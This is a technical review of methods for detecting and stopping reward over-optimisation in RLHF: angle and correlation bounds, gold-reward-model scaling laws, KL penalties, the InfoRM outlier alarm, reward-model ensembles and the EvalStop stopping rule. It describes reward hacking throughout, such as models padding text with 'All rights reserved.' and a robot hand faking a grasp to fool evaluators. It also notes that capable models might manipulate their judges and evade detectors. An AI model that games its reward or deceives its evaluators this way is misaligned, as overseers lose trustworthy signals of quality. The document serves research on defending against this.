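With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell. The theorem implies this, so the result mainly shows that the rule still works when training only approximates steepest ascent. The team had made both rewards, so it could calculate the angle between them, which nobody can do in a real application.

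Stopping early cost a substantial part of the true reward. The ranges below cover the two methods.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% | 14–15% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% | 36–39% |
| Grids, rewards at the exits | 29–31% | 21–22% | 46–54% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% | 68–70% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% | 71–72% |

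The paper does not define the baseline for these percentages, but it is probably the true reward at the end of training. Some of the losses are negative, which means stopping early produced a higher true reward.

About four fifths of the cases had no fall in true reward to prevent, so stopping early could not help them. In the rest, the fall usually had to be large for the rule to help. The team fitted a line to the cases with a fall, and it predicts that stopping early neither helps nor hurts when the fall is about 21% of the full range of true reward. This figure is rough, because the line explains only 23% of the variation.

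### The objection that it stops too early

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader guessed that the rule would usually stop training too early to be useful. The reader's example was the video game Mario, with a proxy that rewards moving right. Early training on this proxy also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so it would increase a strange true reward that rewards falling. Once Mario learns to jump over the pit, that true reward declines. To rule out any such decline, training would have to stop before Mario cleared the first obstacle.

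Another reader replied that the limit on the angle excludes true rewards that opposed to the proxy. The reply is correct in principle, and the experiments partly support it. In the randomly connected problems, the loss was 0.1% or less in half of the cases. Losses were also smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. But the typical loss in the cliff problems was over 40%, which supports the objection, particularly since the team used the exact angle. A cautious user who overestimated the angle would stop earlier and usually lose more.

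A deeper objection in the same discussion was that real proxies usually agree with the true goal in ordinary circumstances and fail completely elsewhere, rather than being slightly wrong everywhere. The angle gives equal weight to every combination of state and action, however rare, so a proxy that looks accurate in practice can still be at a very wide angle. A readability formula may be such a proxy, and if so, the rule might allow hardly any training when θ is set accurately.

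### Obstacles in language models

The angle θ is unknown for a language model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements, or from the amount of data used to train a learned reward. An estimate based on ordinary outputs would miss the unusual ones where a proxy is most likely to fail.

Estimating the policy's position also takes a great deal of computation. If we treat a whole summary as one action, the occupancy measure has a coordinate for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 135 tokens, that is about 10⁶³⁴ coordinates for each prompt. The team proposes approximating the measure from samples of the policy's behaviour, but warns that this may be computationally demanding and noisy.

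Even with perfect measurements, the rule would probably stop a language model almost at once. The theory starts from a policy that tries everything equally often, but a fine-tuned model gives almost every possible text a negligible probability. Suppose there were only a million texts, the model wrote only 1,000 of them, and proxy scores varied as much among those 1,000 as among the full million. Training rewards only texts that the model writes, so it would move probability only among the 1,000. The gain per unit of movement could then be at most √(1,000/1,000,000), or 3.2%, of the proxy's size, so the rule would stop training before the first step for any θ above 1.8°.

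### Replacing the angle with a correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing the rewards only on a starting policy's outputs. It uses the correlation r between proxy and true reward across those outputs instead of an angle. Texts the model never writes don't affect r, so a sample of ordinary outputs is enough to estimate it if someone can judge their quality.

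Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this idea and prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Here g is the gain in proxy reward, and both gains are measured in standard deviations of their own reward under the starting policy. χ² measures how far the policy has moved. For a model that writes a single answer, it is the factor by which training has changed an output's probability, averaged over the trained model's outputs, minus 1.

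Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If the outputs have become three times as probable on average, χ² is 2 and the true reward has risen by at least 0.2 standard deviations. If they have become six times as probable, χ² is 5 and the lower bound on the change is −0.4 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

Karwowski and colleagues also proposed a training objective that subtracts a penalty for moving away from the proxy's direction, with a weight proportional to tan θ. The objective used by Liu and colleagues is closely related, because the relative weight of its penalty is √(1 − r²)/r, which is tan θ if r is cos θ.

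Both later papers use their limits as penalties during training rather than as stopping rules. One could also calculate the limit at each checkpoint and keep the checkpoint where it is highest, but for long texts this would probably be too cautious. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the target in the readability runs, χ² is at least 2,980. With r at 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by 33 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

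The penalty can be useful even without a useful guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. At the best penalty strength for each method, training reached 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty. Finding that strength requires access to the true reward.

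Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values on their language-model task and kept 0.4, which gave the best worst-case result. They also warn that assuming too wide a range of possible true rewards can make a policy overly cautious.

Another way to lose less improvement to early stopping is to collect more information at the stopping point. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that pauses there, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller θ, and then continues. They prove that it eventually reaches the best policy if the proxy can be improved as often and as far as necessary. For a summarisation model, this might mean asking experts to rate the latest outputs and revising the reward before resuming training. The team left practical development to future work.

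*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a different kind of theorem, about methods that select among a model's outputs without changing the model. Under general conditions, as selection becomes stronger, the true reward either only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once, so if it has risen and begun to fall, stronger selection will not raise it again. This would make the best selection strength easier to find by testing, but finding the turning point still requires some measure of the true reward.

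### Slowing progress is not a growing spread

The proof does not support alarms based on spread, because the rule of Karwowski and colleagues depends on the average proxy reward and the distance the policy has moved, not on the variation between outputs. In the triangle, the standard deviation of the proxy across samples falls from 1.25 at the start to 0.49 at the boundary and zero at the end. It falls this way whether the extra sentence is "All rights reserved." or a helpful definition.

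*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports early stopping on a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but uses the number of unusual outputs as its signal rather than growing spread in the proxy score. GPT-4 preferred the stopped model's answers to those from full training, with or without a KL penalty. This evidence is experimental, and the method has no worst-case guarantee.

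If the geometric rule applies at all to the readability runs of Wang and colleagues, the relevant sign would be the plateau in the readability score, not the later surge in spread. The rule might have stopped training before the trailing phrases multiplied if the model was still changing during the plateau, because its gain per unit of movement would then have been low. If the model had almost stopped changing too, the gain per unit could have stayed high. The published results don't report how far the model moved, so we can't tell which happened.

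## Experiments that judge the stopped model by a stronger standard

Karwowski and colleagues defined the true reward themselves, which isn't possible for real text. Researchers can instead approximate it with a large scoring model, called a gold reward model. This model scores the outputs throughout a run, but its scores are never used as rewards. They show when quality peaked by this standard and how much quality would have been lost by stopping later.

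### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, because collecting enough human judgements for many runs would have cost too much. Their gold reward model was an existing 6-billion-parameter OpenAI model. A language model generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was labelled better. The team made 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to raise a proxy's score, in most runs without a KL penalty.

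The team found that one formula fitted the rise and fall of the gold score well:

$$R(d) \;=\; d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

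Larger proxies had a smaller β but almost the same α, so increasing the proxy's size mainly postponed the decline. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

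The team's most severe test of the approach used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The formula for this case is d(α − βd). They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where the formula held.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The formula for the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve, so the curve's shape is not peculiar to PPO or to one gold reward model.

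### Why quality falls at all

A proxy with random errors would not produce this curve. Suppose the proxy score is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is then a fixed share of the gain in proxy score:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

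If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent improvement in the proxy score is real, so quality never falls and there is no reason to stop.

The team attributes the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training comparisons, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* states that aggressive optimisation with PPO "inevitably harms ground-truth quality" at high divergence. That is true for errors like the preference for length, but not for random noise.

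If unfamiliar outputs cause the fall, training the proxy on more varied answers should delay it by keeping the proxy reliable for longer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier studies took the proxy as given and did not examine how far the answers in its training data had moved from the starting model.

### How precise a stopping signal must be

The formula also shows how much a badly timed stop costs. Setting its slope to zero gives the best stopping point:

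$$\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta d^{*}$$

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a divergence of about 20 nats, and falls back to zero at 148 nats.

If we write k for the actual stopping distance divided by the best one, both coefficients cancel, and the share of the best gain that remains is

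$$\frac{R(k\,d^{*})}{R(d^{*})} \;=\; k\,(1-\ln k)$$

| Stopping distance, compared with the best | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 33% |
| Half | 85% |
| Four fifths | 98% |
| One and a half times | 89% |
| Twice | 61% |
| 2.7 times | 0% |

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d was roughly proportional to the number of steps. If the best checkpoint is at step 1,000, any checkpoint from about step 590 to step 1,480 keeps at least 90% of the gain. Stopping at half the best distance because of a false alarm loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at twice the best distance loses 39%. On such a curve, it is better for an alarm to be somewhat early than late by the same factor.

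This tolerance depends on a smooth decline. In the readability runs, the text deteriorated rapidly once trailing phrases became common, so the window for stopping after the peak was probably much narrower.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the reward model's unbounded score with a bounded one that rises quickly at first and then levels off. In experiments with Gemma2-2B, a successor to the model in the readability runs, the paper reports that this reduces the variance in training and makes the timing of an early stop less critical.

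A KL limit chosen for one proxy is a poor guide to the best limit for another. In the example, raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from 20 nats to 7, and lowering it to 0.3 moves the peak to 106. Because the curve is flat near its peak, stopping at 20 nats would still keep about 80% of the best gain in either case. But estimating α and β requires a gold score.

### A KL penalty as a substitute for stopping

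Gao and colleagues also trained with several KL penalty weights to test whether the penalty improves the result. They found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. In the example above, the gain is 1.74 whether a penalty holds the model at 12 nats or a run without a penalty stops there. They therefore describe the penalty's effect as "akin to early stopping".

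The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably increase the gold score. Anyone comparing penalised and unpenalised runs by their training curves would therefore have overestimated the penalised ones.

The result comes from only one size of language model and proxy, both with 1.2 billion parameters, and from mostly default PPO settings. The team warns that the result may be particularly sensitive to those settings.

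A later experiment in *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the proxy's training comparisons. Raising the penalty weight improved stability at first, but weights above 0.001 considerably worsened the final gold score. This is consistent with a penalty acting like early stopping, since a small penalty would let the model go past the peak and a large one would keep it from reaching the peak. However, the same pattern could appear if the penalty changed the model's quality at each divergence.

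In practice, a researcher has to set the penalty's weight before the run, with little idea where the peak will be, but can choose a checkpoint afterwards.

### Holding the proxy reward at a limit

Another method continues training but holds the proxy reward at the level where it stops being useful. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed this for several rule-based rewards at once, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted their method to a single reward model. To find this level, the experimenters first train models without a KL penalty and plot the proxy score against the gold score. They call the proxy score at which the gold score peaks the proxy point. They repeat this several times and keep the most cautious value.

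They then train a new model to reach that value while staying as close as possible to the starting model. In the standard form of such a problem, the training program solves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\mu}\;\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}) \;+\; \mu\,\big(r^{*} - \hat J(\pi)\big)$$

where r* is the proxy point, Ĵ is the average proxy reward and μ is a weight that changes during training. While the reward is below r*, μ rises and the reward counts for more. Once the reward passes r*, μ falls, if necessary below zero, and further increases no longer pay. Unlike an early stop, this leaves the program free to look for a model with the same score and a smaller divergence.

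Separate limits would suit a reward like the readability one, which adds a word measure to a sentence-length measure. A limit on the sentence-length measure would remove the incentive for trailing phrases once sentences were short enough, while the vocabulary could keep improving. Ribeiro and colleagues' reward for a requested reading level works similarly, except that a reader's request sets the level.

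The drawback is that finding the proxy point takes several complete runs scored by a gold model. Anyone with those scored runs could keep the best checkpoint from one of them, so the method is useful only if the same point applies to later runs. A later model that reached the same proxy score through a new exploit would satisfy the limit and still be worse.

### Training again after a reward model fails

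A team that has stopped a run can collect fresh judgements on the model's latest outputs, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to m such rounds, on the assumption that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up:

$$R(d) \;=\; d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln m)$$

This equals m times the gain from one round of length d/m. Four rounds, each stopped at its peak, would therefore give four times the gain of one. The authors expected this relationship to stop holding beyond some number of rounds.

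Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a language model with 410 million parameters, main proxies with 70 million and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, but gains diminished after the third round and some over-optimisation remained.

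The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the language model from its supervised version each round. The team also tried continuing from the latest language model, which is the setup where Gao and colleagues' distances would add up. In that case, a model that had over-optimised in the first two rounds did not recover. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because its outputs had lost variety. Starting from a blend of the earlier and later models helped on average, but the most over-optimised runs still did not recover.

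These failures suggest that stopping early can do more than preserve quality in the current run, because it also leaves a model that can still learn. Wolf and colleagues also conclude that early stopping matters when training continues from an earlier round, though they ran every round to its full length.

They also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Average scores can match even when the highest scores differ, and training favours the outputs that score highest. The discrepancy shrank at first, then grew again at high divergence, fastest in the first round. This is some evidence that the shape of the score distribution changes as over-optimisation sets in. But the calculation needs gold scores, so it could not serve as a warning sign in an ordinary run.

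### An alarm based on unusual outputs

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* comes closest to testing an automatic alarm, because the alarm ended a run and a separate judge assessed the result. The alarm requires a special reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Its training maximises

$$I(S;Y) \;-\; \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where X is the text, S is the compressed representation, Y records which of two answers people preferred, and I measures how much one of these reveals about another. The first term favours information that predicts preferences, and the second discourages keeping anything else about the text.

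The detector compares the representation s of each new answer with the mean μ and covariance Σ for the supervised starting model's answers:

$$D^2 \;=\; (s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting model's answers vary little. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that deviates by 0.5 in the first number has a D² of 0.25, while one that deviates by 0.5 in the second has a D² of 25. The ordinary distance is the same for both. In the paper's comparison, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the exploitative answers from the rest.

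If the starting model's representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each answer a p-value. In the two-number example, the p-values are 0.88 and 0.000004. The Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP, is the share of answers below a chosen level:

$$\text{MOP} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\,[\,p_i < 0.01\,]$$

About 1% of the starting model's own answers should fall below that level by chance. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because the team leaves out the most distant of those answers when fitting the distribution.

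*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports that MOP stayed low at first and later rose sharply during training against an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 labelled answers as exploitative if they were very repetitive, refused harmless requests or strayed from the question, and those answers were the outliers in tests of four language models on fifteen datasets. MOP does not work with the internal representations of an ordinary reward model, where outliers are often harmless. Using MOP therefore requires training InfoRM, even if another score provides the reward.

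A readability project would need preference judgements for that, which Wang and colleagues did not use. MOP might also miss their exploit. The phrase "All rights reserved." is not repetitive text, a refusal or a long digression, and InfoRM learns to discard details that do not affect people's preferences. If it discarded the phrase, the representation would barely change.

### When the alarm ends a run

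Miao and colleagues' earlier version of the detector came with an explicit stopping rule. It groups the new answers into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model. Multiplying each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adding up the results gives the Cluster Separation Index, C. At evaluation t, the program calculates

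$$\varepsilon_t \;=\; \frac{|C_t - C_{t-1}|}{\text{average of all earlier changes}}$$

and stops if ε exceeds 10. If the earlier changes averaged 2, a change of 25 would end the run and a change of 15 would not.

This rule suits abrupt failures. In one of Miao and colleagues' runs, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The rule is slower to detect gradual damage, because the average rises along with the latest change. Even if the change doubled at every evaluation, the rule would not fire until the eleventh, when the change was 1,024 times the first. The rule also uses the absolute change, so a sudden improvement could stop the run. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring has some delay. They report no results for a stopped model in the appendix that sets out the rule.

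In the later paper, Llama 2 was trained with rewards from an ordinary reward model. In comparisons using requests from two datasets, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, GPT-4 preferred the stopped model to one trained in full and to one trained with a KL penalty. The paper's account of the experiment does not give the level of MOP at which training stopped.

The advantage over the KL penalty may depend on the test. In its main experiments, the paper compared a model trained against InfoRM with models trained against an ordinary reward model. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM model won and lost, leaving out ties, and a narrower margin between them means a stronger opponent.

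| Test questions | Against a model without a KL penalty | Against a model with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 58.5 to 13.9 | 64.4 to 9.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | 55.1 to 15.6 | 45.2 to 19.9 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 63.6 to 7.6 | 34.9 to 28.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 65.1 to 7.2 | 39.6 to 24.6 |

The KL penalty helped greatly on the two safety datasets, Anthropic-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. It helped less on AlpacaFarm and seems to have hurt results on Anthropic-Helpful. The early-stopping experiment covered only AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, where the penalty was weakest, so the penalty might have matched or beaten early stopping on the safety datasets.

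These results are also in some tension with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty and an early stop give the same quality at the same divergence, which implies that a well-chosen penalty should match a well-timed stop. These experiments used a penalty weight picked by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, and it may have been too strong for requests for help. Alternatively, the equivalence may not hold for this model.

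The improvement over full training shows that stopping helped, but not how much of the improvement is due to MOP. Any stop shortly before the decline would have helped, including one at a fixed number of steps. A fair test would choose that number from earlier runs, then compare the fixed stop with MOP on new runs.

Both Llama 2 and the version of GPT-4 that judged it date from 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced them. A stronger model might find exploits that InfoRM does not detect as unusual, and a stronger judge might rank the answers differently. The detection results extend to Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, but only at 7 or 8 billion parameters.

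### Disagreement between reward models

When several reward models score the same answer, the spread of their scores can reveal an exploit that fools only some of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, studied such panels against a gold reward model. A training program can reward the average of the panel's scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance:

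$$r \;=\; \bar r - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_K)$$

Suppose five reward models each give an ordinary answer a score close to 1. Another answer contains an exploit that earns 3 points from two of the models and nothing from the other three. Averaging favours this answer, which has a mean of 1.2, but taking the minimum favours the ordinary one, because the exploitative answer's lowest score is 0. Its variance is 2.16, so subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ at 0.1, gives it 0.98, just below the ordinary answer.

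Averaging alone seems to achieve little. Wolf and colleagues found no significant gain from it over the latest single reward model, and note that Coste and colleagues' results were similar. Using the proxies' lowest score as the reward worked considerably better when the proxies had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. By the fourth round, it came close to the best method, which trained one reward model on all the data.

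A panel cannot detect an error that all its members share. Write the score from reward model i as quality q plus a shared error c and an individual error eᵢ. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}_i(q + c + e_i) \;=\; \operatorname{Var}_i(e_i)$$

so the shared error disappears from the spread. It remains in the average, however many models one adds. If the shared and individual errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the error of a single model has a standard deviation of 1.41. Five models reduce this to 1.10, and no number of models can bring it below 1. *Helping or Herding?* reports that panels reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

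Readability formulas share an error of this kind. ARI and Flesch Reading Ease both favour short sentences, so combining them would not penalise boilerplate such as "All rights reserved."

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) traces over-optimisation mainly to a wide spread in the size of a single reward model's internal vectors. It adds a term to reward-model training that pushes the scores in each batch to sum to zero, which discourages extreme scores. In one experiment with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the change made the trained language model's answers 40% shorter and raised its win rate by 7%. The spread in vector size is a property of the reward model that one can correct before the fine-tuning run begins, so it does not indicate when to stop.

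### The stronger standard is also a proxy

A gold reward model cannot detect exploits that also raise its own score. The proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its labels. If the gold model overvalued confident answers, the proxies would learn to overvalue them too, and the increase in confidence would count as a real improvement. The gold score might then peak later than human judgements would. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

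In the MOP experiments, GPT-4 labelled the exploitative answers used to show that the detector was accurate, and it also judged the stopped model. If GPT-4 misses some kind of exploit, the detector can appear accurate even though it misses that exploit too, and the final model can appear good even though it still uses it. The team had GPT-4 judge every pair twice with the order reversed, which corrects for a preference for the first answer but not for a particular style. Miao and colleagues also found that the wording of GPT-4's instructions affected the win rates.

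A measure can be independent of the reward but still insensitive to the exploit, as BERTScore was to trailing phrases. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) detects over-optimisation using scores on the tasks for which people will use the model. These scores do not depend on a gold reward model, but they cover only what those tasks test.

More capable models may make this worse. Gao and colleagues considered their language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold for models that could do so. A model that could detect which outputs its judge rewards might raise the proxy and gold scores together.

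Human judges can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues recall an experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. The evaluators' approval would have kept rising as the illusion improved, so a stopping rule based on that approval would not have ended the run.

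## Rules that stop when a held-out score falls

A held-out measure can help decide when to end a run even if it captures only part of quality. A very simple rule is to score the model at intervals and stop when the score falls. Scores also fall by chance, so the rule has to tolerate some falls. The version Zhang and colleagues proposed in *EvalStop* ends a run after two falls in a row and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score.

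### Two falls in a row

After each evaluation, the program compares the new score with the previous one. A lower score adds one to a counter, and any other score resets it to zero. Suppose the run stops when the counter reaches two, and a model scores 0.50, 0.58, 0.57, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.55. The fall to 0.57 sets the counter to one, the rise to 0.61 resets it, and the falls to 0.59 and 0.55 end the run. The program keeps the checkpoint that scored 0.61.

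The idea of stopping training when a held-out score falls comes from older work on overfitting. In *Early Stopping*, Prechelt tested a version of it on small neural networks in 1998. Zhang and colleagues apply it to a cloud platform where many customers share processors, so ending one job early frees processors for another.

They tested the rule by simulation, without training any language models. Each simulated workload had 200 jobs from five customers, and they repeated every experiment with five random seeds. In the main workload, about 80% of the jobs were RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, here meaning training against a reward model). The rest were shorter LoRA and DPO jobs. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters, and DPO learns directly from preference pairs.

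The simulator made the held-out score decline in 60% of the RLHF jobs. In these jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. The other 40% were healthy, and their score kept rising to the end apart from noise. The program evaluated each job after every 15% of its training, and the stopping rule had no access to the labels.

Three numbers measure how well such a rule detects declining runs. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were declining. Recall is the share of declining runs that the rule stopped. The false-positive rate is the share of runs that were not declining but that the rule stopped.

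| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Average time to finish a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | – | 0% | 0% | 1,124 minutes |
| Two falls in the held-out score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 1,018 minutes |
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 790 minutes |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 1,093 minutes |

Stopping every RLHF job at a fixed point saves the most time, but it also cuts off every healthy job. Zhang and colleagues use this result to argue that time savings alone are a misleading measure of a stopping rule.

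The rule based on training loss is a weak baseline in this simulation. Its precision is the same as stopping RLHF jobs at random, which would be correct about 57% of the time because that share of jobs was declining. The simulator guarantees a result like this because it makes the loss level off between 50% and 70% of the way through training, whether a job is healthy or declining. Real training losses might be more informative.

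### Which jobs count as healthy

The fixed-point rule stops every RLHF job, so its false-positive rate among healthy RLHF jobs should be 100%, but the table gives 64.5%. The lower figure would make sense if the denominator also includes the LoRA and DPO jobs, which the rule never stops. That would also explain why the rate was only 9.7% in a separate workload where 20% of the jobs were RLHF, even though the rule still stopped every RLHF job. The conference abstract by Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describes the 65% figure as a rate "on healthy RLHF".

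If healthy RLHF jobs make up 64.5% of the denominator, and all of the two-fall rule's false alarms were among them, its false-alarm rate for those jobs is 1.5%/0.645, or about 2.3%. That is one healthy run in 43, compared with the paper's figure of roughly one in seventy. The correction is small at this noise level but matters more when the scores are noisier.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | Reported false-positive rate | Estimated rate for healthy RLHF jobs |
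|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% | 11% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 18% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% | 22% |

Precision also depends on how common declining runs are. If a share b of the RLHF runs decline, the rule has recall r, and it stops a share f of the healthy RLHF runs, then

$$\text{precision} \;=\; \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

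With b at 57%, r at 99.3% and f at 2.3%, this gives the reported precision of 98.3%. If only 5% of runs decline, precision drops to 69%, so nearly a third of the stopped runs would be healthy. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of declining runs from 20% to 80% and found a precision of at least 89%, but a careful team with a good reward might see fewer than 20% of its runs decline.

### A decline defined by the score itself

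A simulated run counts as declining when its held-out score falls, and the rule uses this same score to decide when to stop. The high recall therefore shows only that the rule can detect a fall of 0.10 to 0.30 in moderate noise. The rule may miss over-optimisation in real text, where an exploit may barely change the held-out score. For example, the trailing phrases in the readability runs hardly affected BERTScore, so a rule based on BERTScore might not have stopped training as they multiplied.

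The healthy runs are also unusually easy to recognise because their underlying score never levels off, whereas scores in real runs often do. In the readability runs, the score typically reached a plateau before the text deteriorated. On a plateau, only noise moves the score, so two falls in a row are common.

We can calculate how common. If the true score is constant and the noise at each evaluation is independent, all orderings of the measured scores are equally likely. Six scores have 720 possible orderings, and according to OEIS's *A049774*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, 349 of these contain no two falls in a row. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

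$$1 - \frac{349}{720} \;\approx\; 52\%$$

The amount of noise makes no difference, because the rule depends only on whether each score is lower than the last. A fall of 0.0001 counts as much as a fall of 0.1. The chance of stopping on noise alone is 77% with ten evaluations and 97% with twenty. Requiring three falls in a row would lower the chance for six evaluations to 11%.

This also explains why the simulated results worsen as noise grows. When noise is much larger than the underlying trend, declining and healthy runs look equally flat, and the rule stops about 52% of each. The results were partway to that limit at the highest noise level in the table, where the rule stopped 70% of declining runs and an estimated 22% of healthy ones.

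### Why keeping the best checkpoint helps

A false alarm on a flat run does little harm to quality, because all the checkpoints are about equally good, and stopping early saves the platform some computing time. A false alarm lowers quality only if the model would have improved later. The false-positive rate therefore combines harmless and harmful mistakes, and the simulation results do not include the score of the checkpoint that each rule kept.

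Prechelt measured this drawback by training real networks on 12 problems in 1,296 runs and recording where each of 14 stopping rules would have ended each run. All the rules kept the version with the lowest validation error so far. One rule stopped training when validation error, measured every five passes through the training data, rose twice in a row, which is equivalent to a score falling twice in a row.

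In 59% of runs, this rule matched the best result from any of the 14 rules. Its error on separate test data was on average 5.5% higher than that of the best rule for each run. Waiting for eight rises reduced this difference to 1.0% but took more than four times as much training.

A rule based on the size of the rise gave slightly better results for its training time. It stopped once the validation error was more than 1% above its lowest value so far. It trained for about 7% longer than the two-rise rule, found the best result in 68% of runs, and had an excess error of 4.4%. These were small networks that overfitted, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. But the comparison suggests that *EvalStop* could be improved by ignoring falls that are small compared with the noise.

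### How often to evaluate

The number of falls to wait for depends on how often the program evaluates the model. If evaluations are 15% of training apart, a run that peaks at 65% can show a decline only at the 75% and 90% evaluations, and perhaps at one at the end. In the simulation, a rule that required two falls stopped 93 of the 200 jobs on average. Requiring three falls stopped 57, requiring four stopped 2, and requiring five stopped none.

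More frequent evaluations appear to save much more computing time.

| Interval between evaluations | Computing time saved |
|---|---|
| 5% of training | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

The 24.1% saving is suspiciously large. If 57% of RLHF runs decline and they peak on average at 65% of training, stopping every one of them at its peak would save only about 20% of compute. A rule that waits for two falls must stop later than the peak, so it should save less. If the simulator follows its published settings, part of the saving probably comes from runs that the rule stopped while they were still improving. The paper gives no precision or false-positive rate for this interval, so a platform operator could not tell how much of the saving came from runs that had already peaked.

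Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is to replay the rule on real training logs. They also note that the noise they use is independent from one evaluation to the next, while real errors may persist or occasionally be very large.

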